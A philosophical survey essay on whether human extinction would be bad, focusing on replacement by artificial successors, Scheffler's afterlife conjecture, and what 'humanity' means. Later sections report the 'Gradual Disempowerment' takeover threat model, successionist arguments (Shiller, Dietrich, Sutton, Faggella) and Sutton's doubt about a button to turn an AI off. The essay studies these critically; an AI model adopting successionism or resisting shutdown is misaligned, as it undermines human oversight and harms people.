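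Someone could give the welfare of possible people some weight, but less than that of actual people. Roberts quotes McMahan's admission that this leaves a dilemma. If the reason to create a happy person is weak, the reason to avoid extinction is weaker than many of us believe. If it is strong, people ought to have children far more often than most of us would accept. Even a weak reason seems to count for more against extinction than McMahan suggests, because so many people could be born. At a hundredth of the normal weight, the welfare of 100 future generations would still count for 400 billion units, as much as the welfare of everyone now alive. But then enough new lives could outweigh the neglect of existing people, which Roberts finds hard to believe. She argues that someone who leaves a kitten to suffer does not make up for it by bringing a happy kitten into existence, and she doubts that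 twenty or forty would be enough.

Pummer thinks, in *Adding Happy People*, that we have about as much reason to settle other planets and create trillions of happy lives as we would to prevent trillions of miserable ones.

Neutrality about numbers does not necessarily avoid the preference for replacement. Anyone who thinks that the Risky Policy makes things worse, because future people would do less well than others who could have lived in their place, should apparently also think that a future with humans at 50 is worse than one with successors at 60. They then cannot say that the childless case is exactly as good as each of these futures, because that would make the two futures exactly as good as each other. Mogensen uses an argument of Broome's to make this point about a single extra person, and suggests that the neutral position is more plausible if adding a happy life makes an outcome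 neither better, nor worse, nor exactly as good. This version avoids the contradiction but still implies that replacement is better than human survival.

### Shiller's case for replacement

The philosopher Derek Shiller accepts this kind of result in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*. He argues that once we can design artificial creatures that have significantly better lives than ours and use resources more efficiently, we should engineer our own extinction and leave the resources to them. He doesn't rely on the total view, and he leaves open why we have obligations to future generations.

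He assumes that we will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every way that matters morally. They could be conscious, fall in love and write novels. He gives only a brief argument for this and calls doubt about it very reasonable, especially doubt about whether we could ever know that we had succeeded. That doubt can change which outcome the total view favours. If unconscious machines have no welfare, replacement has a higher expected total welfare than 100 more human generations only if the chance that the successors are conscious is greater than five in six.

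Shiller also assumes that designers could fairly easily leave out our worst traits. On this account, humans grow old, want things they cannot have and treat each other cruelly because evolution selected for survival and not for happiness. But the builders of AI may not select for happiness either. Companies and governments mostly want machines that are useful to them, and Mogensen notes that our treatment of animals may be a bad sign for minds that we view mainly as tools.

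His moral premise, the Future Beneficence Principle, is that we should make a fairly small sacrifice if it would make future people's lives much better, even if this changes who those people are. He derives it from the more widely accepted claim that we should not greatly lower the well-being of future generations for a small benefit to ourselves, even if this changes who they are. When our choices decide who will exist, we cannot lower any particular future person's well-being, because a different choice would have produced different people. So "do not lower future well-being" must mean "do not choose a future with less well-being over one with more". He thinks that if we have a reason not to choose the lower level, we have the same reason to choose the higher one.

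We could instead explain why the Risky Policy is wrong by saying that it leads to people being killed and injured, not that other people would have been happier. This explanation gives us no reason to replace humans at 50 units with successors at 60, since a life at 50 is a good one. But it also implies that a generation would do nothing wrong by using up so many resources that its successors lived at 50 instead of 60, as long as nobody suffered badly. Those who find that unacceptable will have difficulty resisting Shiller's principle.

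His argument also depends on replacement doing little harm to people already alive. He rules out force and suicide, and imagines each generation having fewer children, or having artificial ones, until there are no humans left. The last humans would have their artificial descendants for company, so he sees no reason why they must despair. He calls replacement "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species", but he doesn't say that it is obligatory or that anyone should stop people from having children.

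Shiller considers the objection that we could improve humans instead. He answers that starting from scratch would probably be easier than repairing bodies and minds that nobody designed for repair, and that humans would still need a great deal of land and food. Much of the argument depends on this forecast about technology. If medicine could raise human lives to 60 units, replacement's only advantage would be its efficiency. Shiller also considers the objection that our imperfections give our lives depth, and replies that designers could include whichever imperfections make a life better.

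In a footnote, he extends the same reasoning to animals. He says it is about as plausible that we should eradicate all animal life on Earth to make room for artificial creatures, and that doing so would also end the suffering of wild animals. Some readers will take this as a sign that a premise is false, and he allows that they may read the whole argument that way. They could deny that we owe much to future generations, or claim that humanity has a value no successor could replace. Johann Frick, for example, thinks humanity has final value.

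Shiller concedes a point that helps the second group. If a species is worth preserving, he says, we could keep small communities of humans for the sake of diversity. Suppose 80 million humans replaced the same number of successors in each of the 100 generations. The total would fall by 80 billion units, out of 48,400 billion. The loss would be larger if humans used more resources, as he expects, but a smaller community would reduce it. So even a slight reason for humanity to continue could justify keeping some humans, and his argument would then support a world with very few humans rather than none.

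## What the living and the dead lose when no one comes after them

In the childless and replacement cases, Ruth lives to 80 whether or not humanity continues, so its end does not shorten her life. It could still harm her by making her life worse. If much of what is good in a life depends on people existing afterwards, the argument's second premise, that the end of humanity does not harm the living, is false even when everyone dies old.

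### Scheffler's two scenarios

Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, argues that a great deal depends on whether other people go on living after we die, which is all he means by "afterlife". He asks us to imagine living a normal lifespan while knowing that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after our death. Most of us would be dismayed. Hardly anyone would say that it didn't matter because they would already be dead, and few would try to work out whether the end of all torture made up for the end of all friendship. Scheffler infers that we care about more than our own experiences.

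He also thinks the news would change what people wanted to do. A cure for cancer may be decades away and would mostly benefit future patients, so a cancer researcher who expected the asteroid might well lose interest in her work. The prospect of her own death does not have this effect, since she already works on the cure knowing that she may not live to see it. Scheffler expects people to care less about many other future-oriented activities, such as reforming institutions, keeping up traditions and having children, and perhaps about art and scholarship.

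The asteroid would also kill everybody's children and friends, which would horrify us even if the rest of humanity survived. To set those deaths aside, Scheffler turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* (1992), in which nobody has had a baby for more than twenty-five years. Infertility doesn't shorten anyone's life, but people sink into apathy, and the government opens pornography shops because people are losing interest even in sex. Scheffler admits that a novelist's guess has no special authority, but he finds it plausible that people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of many activities, see less reason to pursue them and stop caring about them. He calls this assumption the afterlife conjecture.

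If the conjecture is right, our attitudes to death are odd. Everyone now alive will die before very long, and we don't treat this as a global emergency. In the infertile world nobody dies any sooner. The only difference is that no strangers will come after us, yet this seems catastrophic. Scheffler concludes that in one respect the existence of people we will never meet matters more to us than our own survival.

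He thinks the end of humanity would seem a catastrophe to people in the infertile world even if robots could do all the nursing, so their worry would not be only about who would look after them in old age. Nor does he think they would be upset only because they had expected humanity to continue, since people who grew up knowing they were the last generation would lack confidence in their activities from the start.

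### Contented people

In the childless case, Glover's drug would prevent this despair. Whether people would still lose anything depends on two of Scheffler's claims. The first, about attitudes, is that many things would matter less to us if we lost confidence that others would live after us. The second, about value, is that many things are worth doing only if others actually do live after us. If only the first claim is true, the drug prevents the harm, but if the second is also true, the drug may only hide it.

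Scheffler says the afterlife conjecture directly supports only the claim about attitudes. To show that we also accept the claim about value, he imagines a powerful being who can either give humanity a future or give us a pill that makes us falsely believe it has one. We would not think these equally good. If we took the pill, our activities would matter to us again, but we would be making a mistake. He grants that the claim about value might be false even if we all accept it. He finds the claim hard to doubt for cancer research, but is less sure about a historian's study of Bulgarian military history.

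Suppose an engineer on Glover's drug happily spends her life designing earthquake-resistant buildings for cities that will soon stand empty. Her work is worth much less than she thinks. Bradley, who measures welfare by pleasure, would say this makes her no worse off, and Epicurus would agree. Someone who thinks a good life includes achieving something worthwhile would say she is worse off without knowing it, like Nagel's betrayed man.

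The harm could be considerable. Suppose Ruth, who will live to 80, is 30 when births stop, and each year after that is worth 0.8 units to her instead of one. Her life then contains 30 + (50 × 0.8) = 70 units instead of 80, so she loses 10, a quarter of what she would lose by dying at 40. She could avoid the loss by finding something equally good to do that does not depend on the future. Scheffler thinks that relief from severe pain would matter as much as ever in an infertile world, and that friendship would still matter a good deal. Games might also keep their value, since putting a hotel on a Monopoly board never mattered outside the game.

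### Joy without a future

The philosopher Mark Johnston thinks much more would survive. In Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, a review of the book that grew out of Scheffler's lectures, he argues that the joy of eating, conversation, music or making love is a proper response to something good, whatever happens later. Gray (2017), in *Scheffler's "Afterlife Conjecture" is Not That Compelling*, holds that life in both scenarios might keep its value and meaning. The apathy in James's novel does not refute this, just as we don't conclude that music has become worthless because depressed people often find no pleasure in it.

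Johnston also denies that strangers yet to be born matter more to us than the people we love. He points out that our lives would be impossible without the Big Bang, but it would be absurd to say that the Big Bang matters more to us than our friends. Scheffler anticipated part of this objection. He says that oxygen is also a condition of our caring about anything, but humanity's survival is different because we also care about it for its own sake. That difference doesn't show how much we care about it, though. Johnston tests this more directly by imagining that everyone you love is in a prison that someone will bomb in an hour. You can save them, but only if a device wipes out humanity once they have all died naturally. He adjusts the case so that the numbers on each side are closer, and says he does not know what he would choose.

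Johnston's main objection is that Scheffler's view leads to an absurd conclusion. Johnston thinks that anyone who says our lives need a human future to be worthwhile should also say that the people in that future must have worthwhile lives. But there will be a last generation. On this view, its members' lives are not worthwhile because nobody follows them, so their parents' lives are not worthwhile either, and so on back to the first humans. Johnston compares this to a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with later investors' money.

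The objection succeeds only if a worthwhile life is impossible without worthwhile lives after it. If successors merely make a life better, the loss from their absence shrinks toward zero in earlier generations. Suppose each member of the last generation loses 10 units because no one follows, and members of each earlier generation lose a tenth as much as those of the next. The parents of the last generation then lose 1 unit each, and people ten generations before the last lose a billionth of a unit each.

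This milder view also explains a joke that Scheffler and Johnston both discuss. In Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall*, nine-year-old Alvy Singer stops doing his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. Scheffler suggests that we are not troubled as Alvy is because we do not know how to think about billions of years. A simpler explanation is that Alvy loses almost nothing from an end so far away.

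But if the loss fades so quickly, it gives people a stake only in the near future. Johnston reports that two of Scheffler's commentators, Susan Wolf and Harry Frankfurt, thought the scenarios showed only that we have self-regarding reasons to want successors. Someone with only those reasons might be satisfied with a few more generations.

### Not wanting to be last

The philosopher Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*, asks why it should matter when humanity ends, given that it must end some time. He argues that it does not matter from an impersonal point of view, though someone who holds the total view will disagree. But he thinks each generation has its own reasons to want the end to come later. People want successors who will think about them and their work, just as many want children so that they can leave behind something they value. He considers this a decent wish, but thinks it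 should give way if the successors would suffer badly.

These reasons explain why Ruth's generation would rather not be the last, but not why it would be better for humanity to last longer. If humanity died out in the year 5000 instead, the people alive then would have no successors, so postponing the end would pass the loss to them.

Cholbi, in *Time, Value, and Collective Immortality* (2015), argues that the hope for humanity's survival does not depend on the attitudes Scheffler describes, such as wanting to preserve what we value or to feel at home in the future. People who lacked these attitudes and cared only about experiences and consequences would have at least as much reason to hope that others live after them. He thinks this also counts against Lenman. The point is clearest for someone who wants the best outcome, since she has a reason to want more people if their lives will be good.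 But her reason concerns those lives and does not show that she loses anything if nobody lives them.

Narveson (1983), in *On the survival of mankind*, thinks that people have an interest in humanity's survival but that morality does not require it. He finds no duty to keep the species going for the sake of people who do not yet exist, because they cannot take part in a social contract or hold rights that limit what we do now. He thinks survival depends on people wanting a future and choosing to have children, and that a state may not use selective breeding or other coercion to secure it. People's shared interest in survival would lapse if everyone took Glover's drug and stopped minding extinction.

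People can also fail to secure a future they still want. Suppose nine in ten adults want humanity to continue, but most would rather leave child-rearing to others. If births fall too far, those who wanted humanity to continue will be disappointed, though no couple wrongs anyone by staying childless. The same could happen in the case of replacement by AI. Narveson's objection to coercion does not rule out a government building nurseries.

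### What earlier people gave up

Even if everyone now alive agreed to let humanity end, the dead could not consent. Kaczmarek and Beard (2020), in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, argue that such a decision would wrong earlier people who sacrificed their lives, health or livelihoods for posterity, because their sacrifices would be less worthwhile than if humanity had continued.

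Jesse Lazear, an American doctor, died of yellow fever in 1900 while investigating how it spreads. His work helped protect people for more than a century, and human extinction would not undo that, though nobody would benefit afterwards. It isn't obvious that this would make his sacrifice less worthwhile, because nobody would need protection from yellow fever either. If doctors eradicated the disease tomorrow, his work would also have no further use, but no one would think he had died for less. Extinction must differ from eradication because he wanted people to live healthy lives, not just to be free of yellow fever. The argument that extinction makes past sacrifices less worthwhile is therefore stronger for people who worked so that later generations could flourish than for those who only wanted to relieve suffering.

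Even then, we need to explain how something that happens after a person's death can harm him. An extinction in 2134 would not have to change a life that ended in 1900. Pitcher pointed out that if the world blew up during the presidency after Ronald Reagan's, it would already be true while Reagan was in office that he was the second-to-last president. In the same way, if humanity dies out in 2134, it was already true in 1900 that Lazear was working for a posterity that had 234 years left.

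But being the second-to-last president is not bad for Reagan. The claim that Lazear is harmed also assumes that a person can be worse off because something he cared about fails, even if he never finds out. McMahan's case of the man killed by a shark supports this assumption, but an example from Parfit suggests a limit. You meet a seriously ill stranger on a train and hope very much that she recovers. Years later she does, but you never hear of it. It is hard to believe that her recovery makes your life go better. The projects someone spends his life on seem to matter more than his mere hopes, so extinction might harm Lazear a little but hardly harm most of the dead, who had only vague hopes for posterity.

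Kaczmarek and Beard could say that we would wrong Lazear even if we could not harm him. A son who promises his dying father to keep up the family allotment, then sells it a week after the funeral, seems to wrong his father. But nobody promised Lazear that they would have children. Parents often give up a great deal in the hope of having grandchildren, yet a daughter who stays childless does not wrong them. Perhaps the cases differ because other people can still benefit from what her parents did, whereas a worldwide decision to stay childless would leave no one to benefit. If so, the dead can claim only that somebody should carry on, and it is unclear who would have to do it.

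### Artificial offspring

Some of the dead, and some of the living, might not need their successors to be human. Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, argues that robots with artificial intelligence could provide the afterlife that Scheffler thinks we need. Danaher counts himself an Epicurean about death, but he agrees with Scheffler that what happens after we die affects how meaningful our lives are now. He points out that people in Scheffler's infertile world mourn the absence of strangers, so a family connection cannot be what matters. He thinks the strangers' species doesn't matter either. On his view, we need beings who think and value things roughly as we do, and who will carry on projects like ours.

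Danaher thinks artificial successors might be even better than human children at carrying on our projects. They need not fall ill, they could survive long journeys to other stars, and no woman would have to bear them. But they should not be much cleverer than us, he says, because they might then stop caring about our projects. He thinks this gives people a reason to create such beings, though other considerations could outweigh it, and people could still have children alongside them. He is not arguing for replacement, but if he is right, it would not necessarily deprive the living of what Scheffler says they would lose in an infertile world.

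Danaher tests the idea by changing Scheffler's asteroid scenario so that the next generation consists entirely of artificial beings who share many of our hopes, and a disaster will destroy them thirty days after you die. He thinks this would dismay us as much as the original. But the disaster kills conscious beings, which is bad in itself and could explain the dismay. Scheffler moved from the asteroid to infertility to avoid a similar problem, so Danaher should imagine artificial beings who live out their lives and make no successors. Even if that also dismayed us, it would not show that artificial successors are as good as human ones. Someone who lives in a caravan because his house burned down can dread losing the caravan without thinking it as good as the house.

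In a note to his first lecture, Scheffler suggested that if a new species of nonhuman persons appeared as humans died out, they might be "some consolation", depending on what they were like and how their history was related to ours. He doubted that we would think them as good as human survivors, partly because they would not give us what he calls a personalized relation to the future, the feeling that we would still have a place in the world after our deaths, as if we had left a party early. But he was imagining a species that appears suddenly, whereas AI successors in the replacement case would have grown up among humans. They might have nursed Ruth and might remember her stories, and she might feel more at home in their future than among humans a thousand years from now.

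How well artificial successors would substitute for human ones also depends on what people care about. A composer might be content with them as an audience, but Scheffler's main example, cancer research, does not carry over so easily because they would not get cancer. If humans died out slowly, there would still be human patients for generations, so a cancer researcher would lose less than in the asteroid scenario, though still something. Someone who hopes that people will always live in her village and sing its songs at weddings might lose nearly everything she hoped for.

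Danaher's argument also requires that the successors be conscious, or at least that we can reasonably believe they are. He says we can only infer consciousness from behaviour, in our children as much as in robots. But we also know that our children's brains are like ours and develop in the same way, which we would not know about robots. If the successors were unconscious, the composer would have no listeners, even if they applauded.

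### How much of the loss this explains

The second premise is less secure than the definition of the childless case suggests. Without something like Glover's drug, the last generations would probably find some of their work pointless, and their distress would count as a harm under Finneron-Burns's contractualism. If achievement is part of a good life, even contented people might lose something. Someone with a person-affecting view can therefore object to the end of humanity on behalf of the living, and perhaps a few of the dead.

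On the total view, these harms are small compared with the welfare that future people would have had. The end of humanity would surely reduce the total welfare of people now alive by less than half. On the earlier figures, half would be 200 billion units, while the next 100 generations would have had 40,000 billion.

The harms to the living explain our attitudes fairly well. The end of humanity alarms us if it is near but not if it is a billion years away, as we should expect if our alarm is mostly about our own lives and projects. These harms explain less well why Glover thought the contented end he imagined would be terrible. According to hedonism, that end would not harm the living at all, and according to other theories of well-being it may harm them only modestly. If Glover's judgement is right, most of its support must come from something other than harm to the living.

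The losses are also losses to individual people. *Unfinished Business*, an article on an idea of Jonathan Bennett's, is about important business that humanity would leave undone, whereas the project of Scheffler's cancer researcher is her own. Many such projects taken together still belong to the individuals who have them, just as a choir does not gain an interest of its own because many of its singers want a heated rehearsal room.

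## What "humanity" means, and whether AI successors would continue it

Nobody is left at the end of the childless case, so we hardly need to define "humanity" to know that it is gone. The definition matters more in the replacement case, where the last human has died but the hospitals are running, someone is writing novels, and the successors who nursed Ruth still tell her stories. Humanity has ended if it is a biological species, but if it is a civilisation, it may only have changed its members. In that case, replacement could not harm humanity by ending it.

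### Four senses of the word

In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns starts from the Cambridge English Dictionary's definition of humanity as all living human beings. On this definition, humanity consists of whoever belongs to *Homo sapiens* at a given time, and it dies out when the last of them dies, as the dodo did. She compares humanity to a forest, which outlasts each of its trees as long as new ones grow.

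"Humanity" can also mean a lineage, the line of parents and children from our remote ancestors through us to our descendants. This lineage includes animals that were not *Homo sapiens*, and it might one day include descendants who are not *Homo sapiens* either.

People who talk about humanity's achievements usually have in mind a civilisation, with its languages, institutions, knowledge and memory of earlier generations. Finneron-Burns takes from Frick an example that separates civilisation from species. In it, each human generation lives and dies without knowing that an earlier one existed, so everyone has to start from nothing. The species carries on, but Frick thinks much of what we mean by "humanity" is missing.

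"Humanity" can also mean a set of capacities, such as reason, complex language, sensitivity to moral reasons and the ability to make art. Machines could qualify as human more easily in this sense than in any other. But a set of capacities cannot be better or worse off, so anyone who thinks that the end of humanity would harm humanity must mean something that has those capacities, such as a species or a civilisation.

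### Finneron-Burns's cases

Finneron-Burns describes several cases in which humanity survives in one sense but not in another. In Last Man Standing, a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves and have children but cannot rebuild the population. The species has survived, but she thinks humanity is over. She doubts that people who worry about extinction would be satisfied if a few happy people were left. Someone who holds the total view might be slightly comforted, since a few good lives contain more welfare than none.

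Finneron-Burns considers a hypothetical "Stupid Virus" that takes away everyone's ability to reason. Human bodies would go on living and reproducing, but complex language, art and science would end. She argues that people who fear extinction because it would cut short the arts and sciences should find the virus just as bad, so their concern cannot be for the species as such.

In Hell on Earth, every human life is wretched, perhaps because of a climate catastrophe or a totalitarian world government. In her final case, people upload their minds to computers, or AI becomes conscious, and no biological humans remain. The machines reason, make discoveries and have emotions, and they may live longer than we do because they do not fall ill.

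The table sets out what each sense implies about the four cases, next to Finneron-Burns's own verdicts.

| Case | All living humans | Lineage | Civilisation | Capacities | Finneron-Burns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A last couple | Survives | Survives | Mostly lost | Survive in two people | Over |
| Reason destroyed | Survives | Survives | Lost | Lost | Over |
| Universal misery | Survives | Survives | May survive | Survive | Over |
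| Artificial minds only | Over | Over, unless the machines count as descendants | May survive | Survive | Over |

She concludes that humanity consists of human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing, all of which are necessary, so humanity ends in every one of her cases. She adds that it is no better for intelligent life to continue without humans than for humans to go extinct. This does not follow from her definition, because someone could agree that humanity ends in both cases and still prefer a world of happy successors to an empty one.

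The requirement of flourishing also creates a problem. Suppose a world government makes everyone miserable for a century and then collapses, and the next generation lives well. On her definition, humanity went extinct under the tyranny and came back afterwards, even though people kept having children throughout. It is more natural to say that humanity survived a terrible century. Finneron-Burns points out, when discussing Frick, that flourishing might be part of what humanity is or might only give humanity its value, and this example suggests the second.

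Her verdict on the last couple has a similar weakness. She thinks humanity is over because the couple are unlikely to flourish or to carry on scientific and cultural progress. But Stone Age bands made hardly any scientific progress for thousands of years, and we count them as part of humanity. Her verdict on the virus is more convincing, since people who could neither reason nor speak properly would lack abilities that every known human society has had.

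Whether humanity would survive replacement by AI depends on whether it requires human bodies. Finneron-Burns accepts that she must explain what is so special about those bodies if machines can do everything we value in humans. Drawing on Bernard Williams's *The Human Prejudice* (2006), she answers that it may make no difference to the universe whether humans or robots write symphonies, but it matters to us because we feel kinship with our own kind. This kinship explains why people would mind being replaced, but it is less clear that it belongs in a definition of humanity. A man may be heartbroken if a stranger takes over his restaurant instead of his daughter, but if the stranger keeps the cooks and the menu, the restaurant continues.

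### Definitions that include machines

The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord define "humanity" more widely. Bostrom uses it for intelligent life that originated on Earth. Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), uses it for human beings because they are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons, and says it should also cover any "new kinds of moral agents" that we give rise to. If AI successors could reason about right and wrong, they would belong to humanity on either definition, so replacement by them would not be humanity's extinction.

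Bostrom's wording is too broad. Suppose humans die out, and fifty million years later the descendants of octopuses build cities and study physics. They would fit his wording because they are intelligent and come from Earth, but it would be strange to say that humanity had returned. Ord's version excludes them because we did not give rise to them. But it would include moral agents that emerged by accident from an abandoned laboratory, knew nothing about us and had no interest in anything we had done. To count as a continuation of humanity, successors presumably need to inherit something from it.

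Finneron-Burns says that Bostrom accepts replacement, and cites his remark that the biologists' concept of a species need not match what is worth valuing. But Bostrom then describes our species evolving, or using technology on itself, until it can no longer interbreed with people like us. He says this need not be a catastrophe, and might be very desirable, depending on what we changed into. That differs from building something else and then dying out, so a person could accept Bostrom's point and still object to replacement.

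Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, calls the wide definition a linguistic trick. Most people take "human extinction" to mean the end of *Homo sapiens*, but someone who counts our posthuman successors as human can say they oppose human extinction while working to end the species. Torres therefore distinguishes terminal extinction, in which our species dies out, from final extinction, in which it dies out and leaves no successors. Replacement by AI would be terminal extinction but not final extinction.

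The distinction is useful, but the accusation hardly fits Bostrom and Ord, who state their definitions openly. Still, someone who hears only that they want to prevent human extinction could easily misunderstand them. The wide definition also doesn't make any loss smaller. A woman who hopes that people will always sing her village's songs at weddings has the same reason to grieve if that stops, whether or not we call the successors human.

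### Changing, having children and giving way

A species can disappear by evolving into a new one, without its lineage dying out, which palaeontologists call pseudoextinction. Suppose that in half a million years our descendants differ from us so much that they could not have had children with us. Each child along the way would have belonged to the same species as its parents, and there would have been no last human. Finneron-Burns presumes that most people who study existential risk would see nothing particularly bad in this.

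Languages are similar. Latin turned into Italian over many centuries. Each generation understood its parents, and nobody was the last speaker of Latin, though an ancient Roman could not understand modern Italian. Etruscan, once spoken in part of the same country, left no descendant language. Parents stopped passing it on, their children grew up speaking Latin, and eventually the last speakers died. This need not have harmed anyone, and Latin probably kept a few Etruscan words.

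Biologically, AI successors would replace humans as Latin replaced Etruscan, without descending from them. In a September 2025 conversation about succession with the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, the computer scientist and Turing Award winner Richard Sutton raised the comparison with Neanderthals giving rise to *Homo sapiens*. But Neanderthals were mostly a separate branch of the family. They disappeared as *Homo sapiens* spread, leaving a small share of their DNA in many people alive today, so the example is closer to Etruscan's replacement by Latin than to descent.

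In the same year Sutton also compared AI systems to children. According to Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he asked whether parents would want a button for turning a child off if it did the wrong thing. The comparison is better than biology alone would suggest, because adopted children belong to their families without inheriting their parents' genes. A family that adopted in every generation would remain the same family and keep its traditions. If humanity is like a family in this respect, AI successors could be its heirs because of their upbringing.

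An adopted child, however, already resembles its parents because it is human. An artificial child would resemble them only as far as its makers were able and willing to make it. A company building a machine to route cargo has little reason to give it human traditions such as recipes. Any resemblance might also fade. Sutton told Patel that people make children without understanding how intelligence works, whereas designers who understand it can change it in different ways and at different speeds. He expects AIs to design further AIs. Over many rounds of redesign, a culture could lose its human inheritance far faster than it would through evolution.

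Uploading looks more like a change within humanity, at least if an upload is the person it came from. Torres argues that an upload would be a different person, because a computer could run two copies of someone, one in France and one in China, and a person cannot be in two places at once. This is a good reason not to regard uploading as a way to live longer. But humanity continues through children, who are different people from their parents. It might also continue through uploads, even if everyone who uploaded died in the process. Those deaths would still harm the people who died.

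### One human fewer at a time

Suppose the world always has 8 billion inhabitants, and in each generation AI successors take another 800 million of those places. After one generation there are 7.2 billion humans and 800 million AI systems, and few people would say that humanity had ended. After five generations the numbers are equal. After nine, 800 million humans remain, about as many as lived in the eighteenth century, and after ten there are none.

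Humanity can end in this story even if nobody can identify the person whose loss ends it. The argument that it never ends assumes that losing one person cannot end humanity. Applied often enough, that assumption implies that humanity exists in a world with no humans. Similar reasoning would prove that a heap of sand is still a heap when one grain is left. The mistake is to infer from the lack of a precise boundary that there is no boundary. Girls become women, for example, even though nobody can name the day on which it happens.

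How clear an end humanity would have depends on what the word means. If humanity is all living humans, it ends on a definite day, when the last of them dies. On Finneron-Burns's definition it ends earlier, when too few people remain to keep a culture going, and no particular birth or death marks that point. If humanity is a civilisation, it might not end at all, provided its AI successors speak its languages, run its institutions and remember its past.

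The change could also take place within human bodies, over many generations. Each generation could have bodies and brains one percentage point more artificial than its parents' and pass this on to its children. The fiftieth generation would then be half artificial, and the hundredth wholly so. No one would be the last human, because every child would be nearly the same as its parents. Sutton allows for something like this, since he predicts that power will pass to AI or to "AI-enabled, augmented humans".

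Whether people turn themselves into artificial minds or machines replace them, the result could be the same world, with 8 billion conscious artificial minds singing our songs. If humanity is a set of capacities, its fate is the same on either route, because the same capacities exist at the end. If humanity is a lineage, it survives when people change themselves and dies out when machines replace them. People who feel that the two routes differ are treating humanity as something with a history, which has to pass from one generation to the next in the right way. They need not think that the end result is worse.

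The replacement case assumes that people live full lives throughout and that nobody forces them out. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to doubt that events would go so well. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work. In the United States, pay for labour makes up about 60% of national income. As AI takes over the work, people earn less and have less say in what the economy produces. Governments funded by taxes on AI profits have less reason to listen to citizens, as already happens in some states funded by oil. An automated police force will not refuse an order, and ideas that harm people can spread without human believers. These losses reinforce one another. For example, if the state makes up for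 lost wages by paying everyone an income, people rely on the state for their living, while the state no longer needs their work or taxes. This can happen without any AI system plotting against people, because companies and governments gain at each step by handing a little more over to AI. People might stay prosperous and lose only their influence, or they might become unable to afford land, energy and food, which could end in extinction. Kulveit and colleagues do not estimate how likely this is, and much depends on whether AI becomes the better substitute for people in nearly every role. If they are right, though, the 4 billion humans of the fifth generation could not reverse the replacement just by changing their minds.

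### What people want humanity to be

Whether AI successors would continue humanity may depend partly on what people want. Loo's 2021 doctoral thesis, *On the Survival of Humanity*, argues that existing theories of what makes a group the same group over time cannot determine who humanity is, because they leave out how its members see it. She proposes that a group's identity depends in part on the desires of the people who might count as its members. If this is right, and if people have certain desires about what would count as humanity's survival, humanity could survive the extinction of *Homo sapiens*. Loo does not claim that it would, but she offers a procedure for finding out, given what people want.

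Loo's claim that identity depends in part on desires is plausible for small groups. When one choir merges with another, whether it survives seems to depend partly on whether its singers think of the new choir as theirs. But desire cannot be sufficient, since humanity would not live on in a tortoise even if the last generation of humans decided that it would. Loo's claim leaves room for other conditions, and AI successors might meet conditions that the tortoise does not.

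It is harder to say whose desires count. If the successors are putative members, they may well want to be included, and in later generations they would outnumber the humans who disagreed. If only humans' desires count, we first need to know who is human. Desires can also change for bad reasons. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to supply companionship and much of culture, so by the time people had to decide whether the successors were part of humanity, AI systems might already have shaped their desires.

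Sutton takes a similar view without the theory. He told Patel that it is "our choice" whether to regard AIs as our offspring and celebrate their achievements, or to say that they are not us and be horrified. He also found it odd to call this a choice, since people hold such strong views about it. Patel answered that calling AIs our offspring settles less than Sutton supposed. The Nazis were human, yet anyone who learned that the next generation would be Nazis would be reluctant to hand over power to them. We need to know what successors would be like to know whether to welcome them.

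### People who favour succession

Some people who work on AI look forward to AI successors, and the roboticist Hans Moravec was an early enthusiast. Truthdig's critical article *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes the claim that our genes "have finally outsmarted themselves" by producing AI. It also quotes the hope that "the children of our minds" will flourish, a phrase that makes replacement sound like parenthood.

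In *After the Humans are Gone* (2007), the philosopher Eric Dietrich argued that the best thing humans could do was to build better machines and then bring about their own extinction. He held that humans are causing a mass extinction of other species and that much of their cruelty to one another comes from evolution, which education cannot undo. He proposed "Homo sapiens 2.0", a race of machines that would have only what is good about us, and he wanted them to keep art and science. The name suggests that the machines would continue humanity, but his argument depends on the human traits they would lack. He also assumed that people could identify the evolved causes of cruelty and remove them without damaging anything they wanted to keep.

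Dietrich considered an objection to his plan. Machines given a finished scientific picture of the world would never have believed in thunder gods, so they might never feel awe, and without awe they might make no art or deep discoveries. The physicist Steven Weinberg had written that the more comprehensible the universe seems, "the more it also seems pointless". Dietrich replied that the machines would still have philosophy, because they would be conscious without being able to explain why, and would not know whether an act is right because of its results or because of the act itself. This gives the machines something to wonder at, but whether they would wonder at it depends on their design.

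Sutton argues in four steps that succession is inevitable: no government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole, researchers will work out how intelligence works, they will not stop at the human level, and over time the most intelligent things will gain resources and power. The last step is the weakest, since the most intelligent people rarely run their countries. Even if AI systems did gain most of the power, humans might survive under them, as gorillas survive under us, though gorillas have fared badly. The argument does not show that humans would disappear, and inevitability would not make their disappearance good.

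Sutton also thinks that people should welcome AI successors. He described the succession to Patel as a "major transition" in the history of the universe, comparable to the formation of stars and planets and the origin of life, because designed things would take over from things that copy themselves. But he also said that change should be voluntary and that it is aggressive to insist that the future go one's own way. These views are hard to reconcile if most people would rather not have successors, because the people building them would then be insisting on their own version of the future.

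Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, wants people to build a "Worthy Successor", a posthuman intelligence so capable and morally valuable that we would gladly have it rule the future instead of humanity. According to Torres, Faggella held a symposium on the idea in a San Francisco mansion in June 2025 and reported that researchers from all the top Western laboratories attended. He held another that September at the New York Academy of Sciences. *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, a Vox article from May 2026, described the September audience as part of a growing subculture of "AI successionists". Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told that audience that AI could be just a tool for us. Faggella replied that Carson was probably in the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

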